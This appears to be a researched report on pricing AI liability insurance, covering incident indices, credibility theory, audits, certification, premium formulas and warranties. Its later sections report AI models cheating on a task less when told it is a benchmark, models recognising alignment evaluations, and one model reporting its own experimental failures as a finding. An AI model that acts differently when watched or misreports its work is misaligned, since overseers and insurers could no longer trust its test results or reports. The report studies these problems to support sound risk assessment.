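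Trout and colleagues think the worst AI losses are becoming more severe, from false refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Part of this change would have happened even if each conversation were no more dangerous than before, because rare and terrible outcomes become more likely to occur somewhere as more people use chatbots. An insurer would have to cover those outcomes whether they came from wider use or more dangerous conversations, so it would need larger reserves in either case.

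### Are failures becoming rarer?

Road-safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to do something similar for AI with an incident index and a usage index, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's safety disclosures and Anthropic's safety disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports to a US child-protection organisation. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, which gets double weight.

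From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year, or doubled, while the usage index grew by about 350% a year, to 4.5 times its previous level. The number of incidents per unit of use therefore changed as follows:

after one year: 2.0 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44

after two years: 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.20

This is a fall of about 80% in two years. If the same fall applied to insured losses, an insurer's forecasts would depend heavily on its choice of exposure unit. Suppose the same companies stayed insured and their use of AI grew in line with the index. An insurer that used its 2023 claim rate per conversation to forecast 2025 claims would expect about five times as many claims as it received. If it used its 2023 rate per company instead, it would expect only about a quarter of the claims it received.

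Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one series at a time, and the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. It rose sharply when they left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, partly because the companies' disclosures for 2023 are incomplete. So the finding depends heavily on public reports and court filings, which are also the series most likely to miss failures inside businesses.

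The report lists many other weaknesses. The index has only three yearly data points, and it mixes actual harm with accusations and with misuse that companies prevented. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the report is mainly about business agents. Journalists may also report fewer AI failures as these become familiar. An 80% fall in the share of failures that reach the public would produce much the same index, even if AI had become no more reliable.

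The one comparison within a single company shows a far smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The actual improvement could be larger if detection also got better. Estimates of incident growth also vary. The broker WTW put growth at around 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*.

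The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, sells AI insurance and benefits if other insurers believe the technology is becoming more reliable. But it publishes caveats and less favourable comparisons alongside the result. The index is reasonable evidence that public reports and lawsuits have grown more slowly than AI use. An insurer could not use it to set a premium, because it does not measure how often an AI agent used by a business causes a loss or how much the loss costs.

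### How many claims are enough?

Chance can mislead an insurer that has few claims, even if its records are perfect, so actuaries use credibility theory to decide how much weight to give the insurer's own claims relative to other evidence. Under a common standard in Werner and Modlin's textbook, an insurer can rely entirely on its own claims experience if there is a 90% chance that the number of claims will be within 5% of the expected number.

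When claims occur independently, their number typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, and it falls within 1.645 times that amount 90% of the time. The standard is therefore

1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, which gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

An insurer with fewer than 1,082 claims gives its own experience a weight of Z = √(n ÷ 1,082), where n is its number of claims, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − Z, to another estimate. The last column below applies to an insurer with 1,000 policies and a 5% claim frequency.

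| Number of claims | Range of chance variation (90% of the time) | Weight on own claims | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±26% | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| 150 | ±13% | 0.37 | 3 |
| 500 | ±7% | 0.68 | 10 |
| 1,082 | ±5% | 1.00 | 22 |

Suppose this insurer had expected 50 claims in its first year but received 40. Its own claims give a frequency of 4%, but with a weight of 0.19 the new estimate is 0.19 × 4% + 0.81 × 5% = 4.8%. The travel company's premium falls by about $180, whereas it would have fallen by about $920 if the insurer had relied on the 40 claims alone. The other 81% of the weight goes to the original 5% estimate, which in an established market would come from years of claims on similar policies but in AI insurance may be a guess.

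The standard of 1,082 claims applies only to estimating claim frequency. To estimate the total cost of claims equally well, an insurer needs more claims, because claim sizes also vary. The standard becomes 1,082 × (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If the standard deviation is three times the average, the insurer needs 10,820 claims, and its 40 claims get a weight of 0.06.

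### Old claims and new models

An insurer that waited 22 years to collect 1,082 claims would be averaging claims from AI systems with very little in common. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake and more ways to cause damage before anybody notices.

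Liability claims lengthen the delay. A customer might receive bad advice in 2026, sue in 2027 and settle in 2029, and the insurer could then use the result to set its 2030 prices. By then, the vendor may have replaced the model several times, and the agent may be used for different tasks. If it only answered questions in 2026 but can pay refunds by 2030, even a large number of old claims would contain no information about mistaken payments.

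Actuaries can adjust old claims for a trend, as they do for inflation, but only if they know the trend. An insurer using the incident-to-usage index could multiply a 2023 frequency by 0.11 to 0.31, depending on which series it left out. The higher multiplier would give an expected loss almost three times as large as the lower one would.

Some evidence stays useful for longer. The Air Canada ruling held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and that reasoning doesn't depend on which model the chatbot uses. Lawyers' fees and the cost of notifying customers of a data breach also change fairly slowly. An insurer can therefore keep using older evidence about severity and the law while giving recent claims more weight when estimating how often claims occur. Trout and colleagues would also use test scores as a partial substitute for claims data.

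### Sharing claims data

Pooling records gives insurers more claims data without a longer wait. If 20 insurers with 1,000 similar policies each combined their records, they would have about 1,000 claims after one year, enough for a weight of 0.96. One of those insurers alone would have about 50 claims and a weight of 0.21. The formula assumes that claims are independent, so the pooled data would deserve less weight if one faulty model caused many of the claims.

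Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database for insurers, similar to CyberAcuView, an organisation that cyber insurers set up to combine data. They want reinsurers to encourage insurers to use the same categories, and they want insurers to require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Such reports could record which safeguards were working, which claims files in cyber insurance often don't.

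Insurers with the most claims may not want to share them with competitors. Trout and colleagues argue that AI claims become outdated so quickly that keeping them private gives an insurer little lasting advantage. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers pooled anaesthesia malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. However, anaesthetic practice probably changed more slowly than AI agents do, so those researchers had longer to learn from old cases.

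Policyholders would also have to notice and report their failures. Fewer than half of the businesses in the BSI study had a formal process for managing AI incidents, and employees sometimes use AI tools without their employer's knowledge. CSIS considers this lack of information the most serious obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a Geneva Association assessment, which found that generative AI fails three of nine common criteria for an insurable risk and has difficulty meeting five more.

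Researchers can recover some of the missing information from public documents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to companies' financial filings, comparing the filing in force when an incident happened with the next one. Insurers could match incidents to policies in the same way, but they would also need to know the model and its version, whether the agent gave advice or acted, which safeguards were on, and how much the policyholder used it. They would have to link related claims as well, since a single wrong answer may lead to separate claims against the deployer, the vendor and the developer.

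CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an AI incident database modelled on aviation reporting. Trout and colleagues propose voluntary, anonymous reports and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, which some states already require of AI developers. In NASA's aviation system, pilots can report near misses without giving their names to regulators. The reports have helped identify hazards, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. An insurer could learn from a similar AI database that agents sometimes pay the same refund twice. To find out how often, it would still need claims from a known group of policyholders and a record of how many refunds their agents had paid.

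## How AI tests and audits could be turned into a premium

An insurer without claims records can test an AI agent and count the failures. If testers ask the travel company's customer-service agent 10,000 realistic questions and it gives five wrong refund deadlines, the insurer knows the number of errors and the number of questions, which public incident databases do not give. The result also describes this agent with its current model and safeguards. For both reasons, Trout and colleagues would set premiums partly from tests until insurers have enough claims. An error rate is only one part of a premium, and the rest would have to come from other kinds of evidence.

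### What each kind of evidence can measure

| Evidence | What it produces | Nearest cyber equivalent | Part of the premium it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A score on a standard set of tasks | An outside security rating | Which applicants to examine more closely |
| Performance evaluation | How often this system fails in ordinary use | A simulated phishing test of a company's staff | Frequency of claims |
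| Red teaming | The worst failures that testers can provoke | A penetration test, in which hired hackers attack a company's network | Severity of claims, and the policy limit |
| Fault-injection test | How far one fault spreads | A trial recovery from backups | Severity of claims |
| Audit of controls | Whether safeguards and procedures exist and work | A security certificate | Eligibility for cover, and discounts |
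| Usage data | How much a company uses AI, and for what | Device counts and cloud providers' reports | Exposure |

A benchmark gives many models the same tasks, so an insurer can compare their scores. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular system. Most benchmarks test a general-purpose model, but the travel company's agent also has written instructions, a copy of the refund policy and permission to make payments. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) takes a similar view in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argues that testing only the underlying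 model cannot show whether a company properly controls the agent it built on that model.

A performance evaluation tests the whole agent on the work it will do. Testers might take a sample of customers' questions and check the agent's answers against the real refund policy. Serious errors may be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If an agent makes none in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a serious error. Software can play the customer cheaply, but someone still has to decide which wrong answers are serious.

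In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the agent fail. Trout and colleagues want these attempts to last for many turns, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth. If testers get the travel company's agent to pay the same $500 refund 400 times in one night, the insurer learns that a $200,000 loss is possible. A more skilful attacker might cause a larger loss, so red teaming does not establish an upper bound on severity, although Trout and colleagues say it can. A fixed restriction gives a firmer bound. If the payment system limits total refunds to $20,000 a day, whatever the agent requests, the company's daily loss through the agent's refunds cannot exceed that amount.

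Red teaming is a poor guide to how often losses will happen. *Insuring Generative AI*, a paper from the German reinsurer Munich Re, suggests simulating many attempts to extract private data and using the success rate to estimate the frequency of privacy losses. But the insurer would also need to know how many attempts attackers will make. If 1% of attempts succeed, there will be about one leak if attackers make 100 attempts and about ten if they make 1,000.

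Fault-injection tests, also called chaos tests, show what happens after something goes wrong. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the method for large computer systems. Testers might make one of the travel company's agents report, falsely, that an airline has cancelled a flight. They would then see whether a second agent refunds every passenger, which could make a single fault expensive, or checks with the airline first, which would prevent further loss.

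An auditor can examine things that no test conversation would reveal, such as whether anyone is on duty at night to switch the agent off. Audits can also affect a policy's conditions. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim if the company's certificate has lapsed or the company misrepresented it.

Usage data would come mainly from model developers and cloud providers, which already record much of what an insurer wants to know. Trout and colleagues list the number of calls to the model, its version, whether the customer has turned on content filters, and how often the agent takes high-impact actions such as payments. Insurers could also use the data to notice when an agent sold for customer support has started giving financial advice. Trout and colleagues compare this monitoring to the devices that commercial motor insurers use to track driving. Partnerships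 to share such data with insurers are still largely a proposal for AI, and they expect insurers to rely on frequent audits first.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate contains

AIUC-1, a standard AIUC launched in 2025, combines several of these kinds of evidence. According to the audit firm Schellman, it covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. A company must pass an audit of its controls, and its agent must withstand thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC repeats the technical tests and revises the standard every quarter.

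AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board shows how this would work for an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, and that the system limits the number or value of its payments and logs each use of a tool. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job. Their report covers what they found, what the company fixed, the results of the retest and the remaining risk.

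An insurer would find this report more useful than the certificate. Two certified agents could have very different results, and the same agent could be a good risk in one job and a bad one in another. Trout and colleagues compare two certified agents, one that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The two agents might share a model and safeguards but differ greatly in how likely a claim is and how much it would cost.

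The certificate can also go out of date before the next quarterly test. For example, the travel company might raise its agent's refund limit from $500 to $5,000 the day after testers leave. AIUC recommends reassessing a system after any material change, including a new model version, new instructions, more permissions, a different group of customers or a near miss, and generally prefers to retest only the affected parts. An insurer could require policyholders to report the same changes, though a model developer may update its model without telling the companies that use it.

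Outside firms do part of the certification. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI also audits companies' policies and operational controls for AIUC-1. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review the code, configuration and logs of the system in use. But in Schellman's partnership announcement, an AIUC co-founder described the technical evaluations as AIUC's own. So AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and sells insurance to companies that pass.

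This creates a conflict of interest. AIUC attracts more customers if the certificate is easy to get, and it gains if other insurers start to require it. Unlike an ordinary certifier, it also has a reason to be strict, because careless policyholders will make more claims. How strong that reason is depends on what share of the claims AIUC pays itself rather than passing to other insurers. Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them work for AIUC, and say they tried to limit the bias by comparing AIUC-1 with three other standards on the same points, using only the published texts.

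Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent for insurers' involvement in safety standards. Property insurers founded it in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. But insurers funded it jointly as a separate organisation, so it did not have to please any one insurer's customers. In October 2026, AIUC launched a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. A rival insurer might still prefer to see the underlying test results.

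The main alternative to AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, certifies how an organisation manages AI. Auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then check how it operates. The certificate lasts three years with annual checks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The standard requires a company to define how it tests its AI, but it sets no minimum score and does not mention false answers by chatbots. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards against them, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and requires the agent to pass tests. An ISO certificate could therefore support a discount for good management, but would not give an insurer an error rate. Its advantages are that it applies to any kind of machine learning and does not require companies to keep up with quarterly revisions.

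Some companies hold both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, added them to its list of certifications in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026). Neither certification would necessarily protect a company in court. Trout and colleagues expect US judges deciding whether a company took reasonable care to look mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, a free government document.

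### A premium built from test results

Trout and colleagues propose this formula, which they describe as schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Exposure is the amount of AI use, and probability is the chance of a claim per unit of use. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the industry. The accumulation factor is an extra charge for failures that affect many policyholders at once. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, so the example below deducts 35% for expenses and profit.

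In an example with invented figures, a small bank's AI customer-service agent holds 2 million conversations a year. The agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 conversations, 1% of these errors lead to a claim, and the average claim costs $8,000. The bank has good safeguards (a factor of 0.8), but finance is a risky sector (1.3), and the insurer adds 25% for accumulation.

2,000,000 conversations ÷ 10,000 = 200 serious errors

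200 errors × 1% = 2 claims

2 claims × $8,000 = $16,000 expected loss

$16,000 × 0.8 × 1.3 × 1.25 = $20,800

$20,800 ÷ 0.65 = **$32,000**

The number of conversations could come from the model developer's usage data, and the rate of serious errors could come from a performance evaluation. The insurer could estimate the $8,000 from what banks already pay when employees give customers bad advice. If the bank held 3 million conversations instead of 2 million, an insurer that charged by use would collect $48,000.

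The insurer should avoid counting a safeguard twice. Suppose a filter cuts the agent's serious errors from 2 in 10,000 conversations to 1. If testers evaluated the agent with the filter on, the lower error rate already includes its benefit, and a further 20% discount for having a filter would make the premium too low. The system factor should reflect only what the test left out, such as how quickly the bank's staff would notice a problem and stop the agent. Similarly, if the $8,000 comes from banks' own claims, it already includes part of the extra cost of mistakes in finance, and the sector factor should cover only the rest.

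### Fire scores as a model for the system factor

An audit may produce hundreds of findings, and the insurer has to turn them into one number such as 0.8. Property insurers solved a similar problem long ago. The Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001) scores how well American communities can fight fires, using a schedule descended from one published in 1915. A community can earn up to 105.5 points for things such as emergency communications, water supply, and the fire department's equipment and training. Insurers generally charge less for buildings in communities with better scores. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to score how well communities adopt and enforce up-to-date building codes.

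Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on how current their safeguards are, how well the company monitors the agents, how they perform in stress tests and how well the company manages its AI. An insurer could multiply the premium by 0.8 for a high score, 1.0 for an average one and 1.3 for a low one. A company would know before applying what to improve to lower its premium, and insurers would not each have to inspect the same agent.

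The result would depend heavily on the weight given to each part. Suppose one agent scores 90 out of 100 in tests, but the company using it scores 50 for management. A second agent scores 55 in tests, and the company using it scores 95 for management. If both parts count equally, the second agent scores higher overall, 75 to 70. If tests make up 70% of the score, the first scores higher, 78 to 67. Insurers would need claims records to know which weighting better reflects the risk.

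As evidence that the property schedules work, Trout and colleagues cite a National Institute of Building Sciences estimate that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. The estimate supports adopting the codes, but it does not show that the schedules give each item the right number of points. Fire scores would also stay accurate longer than AI scores, because a community's water mains change little from year to year, while a software company can replace an agent's model overnight.

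Nuclear insurance may be a closer precedent, because serious accidents are too rare for insurers to learn much from claims. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Insurers can therefore give substantial discounts based on expert judgement. In the bank's case, the safeguards factor of 0.8 cuts the premium by $8,000, from $40,000 to $32,000.

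### The share of errors that become claims

The most uncertain number in the bank's premium is the 1% of serious errors that lead to a claim. No model test measures it. A test can show that the agent told a customer the wrong mortgage deadline, but not whether the customer relied on the answer, lost money, noticed the mistake and demanded compensation. With everything else unchanged, the premium varies as follows:

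| Share of serious errors that become claims | Claims a year | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | $3,200 |
| 1% | 2 | $32,000 |
| 10% | 20 | $320,000 |

By comparison, halving the agent's error rate would lower the $32,000 premium to $16,000. An insurer could measure the agent's performance very well and still set a premium ten times too high or too low.

The travel company's earlier figures show how easily an insurer could make this assumption without noticing. Its agent caused one claim in every 20 million conversations. If it also made one serious error in every 10,000 conversations, only one error in 2,000 (0.05%) became a claim, a twentieth of the bank's share. The difference might be reasonable, since a wrong answer about a mortgage can cost a customer more than one about a baggage allowance, but testing either agent would not confirm that.

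The table probably exaggerates the range somewhat, because if more customers complain, many of the additional claims are likely to be small, which lowers the average claim. Suppose the bank receives the same two $8,000 claims as before and another 18 for $500 each. Then 10% of errors become claims, but the expected loss is $25,000 and the premium is $50,000, far below $320,000. With a $1,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing for the 18 small claims.

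If the bank records its call centre employees' serious mistakes and the compensation it pays, it may be able to give a starting estimate of the share of errors that become claims. An AI agent could produce a different pattern of claims, because it can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, who might then sue together. To measure the share directly, insurers would have to check samples of policyholders' real conversations for errors and compare the results with later claims. Among 100 banks like this one, they would expect about 20,000 serious errors and 200 claims a year. If the claims were independent, that would be enough to estimate the share to within about 14% of its true value, with 95% confidence.

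### When the error is the claim

A performance warranty avoids this problem because the contract defines which failures lead to a payment. An AI vendor promises its customers a certain level of accuracy and compensates them if the system falls short, and an insurer reimburses the vendor. Munich Re has insured such promises since 2018 and now sells the cover as aiSure. It also insures companies against losses from their own AI, for example when a carmaker's quality-control system lets too many defective cars through. A third version covers lawsuits, including those over discrimination, so its price again depends on how often errors lead to legal claims.

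The promise has to be specific. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic gives three examples: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer writes the threshold into the policy and compares the model's predictions with what happened. Mosaic and Munich Re together offer up to €15 million of this cover. One Munich Re customer, the valuation company Barkr, promises lenders to pay the difference if its AI misjudges the value of a luxury asset. Another, the battery-software company TWAICE, guarantees its estimates of the health of electric-car batteries, Carrier Management reported.

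According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the insurer first examines how the vendor built, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses records of past performance to estimate the chance that the model will fall short. The premium depends on the model's quality and on how stable its performance is. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a Munich Re underwriter's presentation to actuaries, adds that the insurer looks at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between groups of cases. A fraud detector that performs well on average, for example, might perform badly every December or on one type of payment.

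Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors above the expected level. To see how that could be priced, suppose a vendor promises to catch 98% of fraud by value for a customer facing $20 million of attempted fraud a year. The contract pays for any missed fraud beyond the permitted 2%. In 18 of 20 past periods the model missed 1.5%, and in the other two it missed 2.5%. If the future resembles the past, there is a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold by half a percentage point, or $100,000. The expected loss is $10,000, and with the same 35% deduction as before, the premium is about $15,400.

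If the vendor promised 99%, the insurer would pay $100,000 in an ordinary year and $300,000 in a bad one. Promising one more percentage point of accuracy would raise the expected loss 12-fold, to $120,000. The policy would then mostly cover the model's normal errors. This is why, as Bertram told The Royal Gazette, an insurer needs past predictions and outcomes to judge whether a promise is realistic.

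Past performance can also be used to price promises about individual predictions. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, several of whom work at Munich Re, estimate the probability that a model's error will exceed an agreed limit. In a simplified version for house valuations, an insurer would:

1. take 1,000 past valuations and calculate how far each was from the sale price
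2. take a house that the model will value next, and work out the permitted error (with a 10% promise, $50,000 for a house valued at $500,000)
3. count the past errors that were larger than the permitted one, which might be 40 out of 1,000, or 4%
4. repeat this for a representative sample of houses and average the results.

For a $200,000 house, the permitted error is $20,000, and perhaps 250 of the past errors, or 25%, were larger. If the vendor values equal numbers of both kinds of house, the estimated chance of breaking the promise is 14.5%. The insurer does not need to know what the new houses will sell for. Singh and colleagues prove that their main method does not, on average, underestimate the chance of failure. Underestimating it matters more to an insurer than overestimating it by the same amount. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*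 (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for models that sort cases into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments.

The proof assumes that the relationship between a house's features and its price stays the same. The mix of houses can change. If the vendor starts valuing more expensive houses, the insurer can adjust by giving more weight to past valuations of similar houses. But if interest rates rise and prices fall by 20%, the old errors no longer show how far wrong the model will be. Prosiegel calls such a change in the relationship concept drift and lists it among the main performance risks.

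Even so, warranties are the easiest kind of AI cover to price from tests. The model makes many predictions, and the correct answers often become known soon afterwards. The contract defines what counts as an error and how much the insurer pays, so the price does not depend on whether a customer sues or how a court rules. Munich Re considers the product suited to frequent, low-cost losses, which also produce data faster than rare disasters. The cover has existed long enough to have some claims experience, according to Bertram, but neither company has published figures showing how accurate the prices have been.

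Generative AI is harder to fit into such a contract because a question can have many acceptable answers. Munich Re therefore wants the policy to cover one specified task, restrict what users can ask, and define exactly what counts as false information. Tests should cover the whole range of permitted questions or a representative sample of them. If the underlying model changes, the insurer may suspend the cover, adjust the threshold or change the price.

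The travel company could probably get a warranty for the agent's refunds, because it can check each one against its own refund policy. Mistaken refunds make up 40% of the agent's $3,000 expected loss. Most of the remaining $1,800 comes from customers' claims, which are harder to cover with a warranty. Under Munich Re's proposal for generative AI, the insurer pays only if there is damage and the model has missed its performance threshold. If the agent gave one customer a disastrous answer about visas but kept its overall error rate within the threshold, the travel company would have to compensate the customer itself.

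## Whether AI test results predict insured losses

An insurer that sets liability premiums from test results assumes that AI agents with better results will cause fewer claims. To check this, insurers would have to compare test results from before each policy began with later claims, as Marsh McLennan did with security ratings. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study for AI agents.

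Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he has seen no public demonstration linking an AI measurement to a price. Proeve advises insurers and used to run operations at a cyber insurance agency. He quotes Gallagher Re, which wrote in a June 2026 report that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Trout and colleagues favour pricing from tests, but they expect insurers to need some years of auditing policyholders to learn which tests predict losses best.

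Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, have come closest to testing whether AI test results predict insured losses. They found no closed insurance claims involving AI agents, so they calculated losses from logs of agents' actions. Their method scores each action by features such as whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do, then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets. In a simulated portfolio, prices set this way differed from the loss by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a single price per product. But the losses came from the researchers' own rules, so the result mainly shows that the method can reproduce those rules.

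Their test on real logs is more informative. They scored 5,000 records of coding agents at work, and a failed run had a higher risk score than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even predictions this weak can help an insurer select customers. If failures were rare and the scores followed a bell curve, the fifth of runs with the highest scores would contain about 36% of the failures. In Gallagher Re's study of security data, the worst fifth of customers similarly produced about a third of the claims. But Gallagher Re counted claims, and a coding agent can fail at a task without costing anybody money.

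Insurers can't rely on the evidence from cyber insurance to predict AI losses. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, examined 357 AI incidents from April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Multi-factor authentication, for example, verifies who is logged in but doesn't check whether an AI agent issued the right refund.

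### What a clean test proves

An agent that makes no serious errors in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, for a simple mathematical reason. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

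(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an insurer that sees no serious errors in 3,000 tests can be confident only that the agent makes fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The small bank's $32,000 premium assumed one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, the bank's agent would make 2,000 serious errors a year instead of 200, and the premium would be $320,000. The clean result is consistent with both error rates. Even an agent with five times the bank's assumed error rate would get through 3,000 tests without a serious error 22% of the time.

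The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 conversations but may learn little more than they would from 30. Thirty clean tests show only that the error rate is below 10%.

Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous conversations. Suppose that only one in 100 of the travel company's conversations involves a refund deadline, and that all the serious errors happen in those. Then 3,000 tests on refund deadlines without a serious error show a rate below one in 1,000 for those conversations, or below one in 100,000 overall. The overall figure depends on the other conversations being harmless, which a smaller random sample could help to check.

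An insurer also needs less data to rank two agents than to price either one. Suppose one agent makes 10 serious errors in every 10,000 conversations and another makes 2. If testers run 10,000 conversations with each, the worse agent will show more errors about 99% of the time. But an insurer that saw 10 errors from the worse agent could only place its true rate between about 5 and 18 in 10,000, so a premium based on that count could be anywhere from a little over half to twice what it should be. No test measures the share of errors that lead to claims, but that share doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for both agents.

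### From the test to real work

Ranking agents by test results works only if agents that do equally well in the test also do about equally well in use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) shows that this can fail. The research group Epoch AI, where Hong works, tried six models on tasks its own staff do and graded the results by the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on the real tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

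*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons for gaps between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real work also requires judgement about what went wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

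Epoch measured the quality of research work, not errors that cost money. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Looking up a refund deadline is also clearly defined, so the gap might be smaller for a customer-service agent, but no one has checked this against insurance claims.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world results they are supposed to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study it cites, error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

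Most of this evidence is about benchmarks. A performance evaluation of the travel company's own agent should come much closer to real use, but it can still miss something new. Last summer's questions, for example, won't show how the agent copes if an airline strike sends it thousands of customers at once. An insurer could close most of the remaining gap by having people check a random sample of the agent's live conversations every month.

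Insurers might look at how an agent fails as well as how often. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern is much easier to deploy than one with higher scores and unpredictable failures. If the travel company's agent makes almost all its errors on visa questions, the company can pass those questions to staff, or the insurer can exclude them from cover. An agent that makes half as many errors, but spread across every subject, might be harder to insure.

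### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, an insurer that relies on the results will underestimate the risk.

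How much better is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
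| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor in both columns, so an insurer would have ranked the two correctly from either. But the insurer could justify a discount of about 40% for the newer model from the first column and 87% from the second. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

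Other evidence conflicts on whether models act differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not say whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment because of concerns about test awareness.

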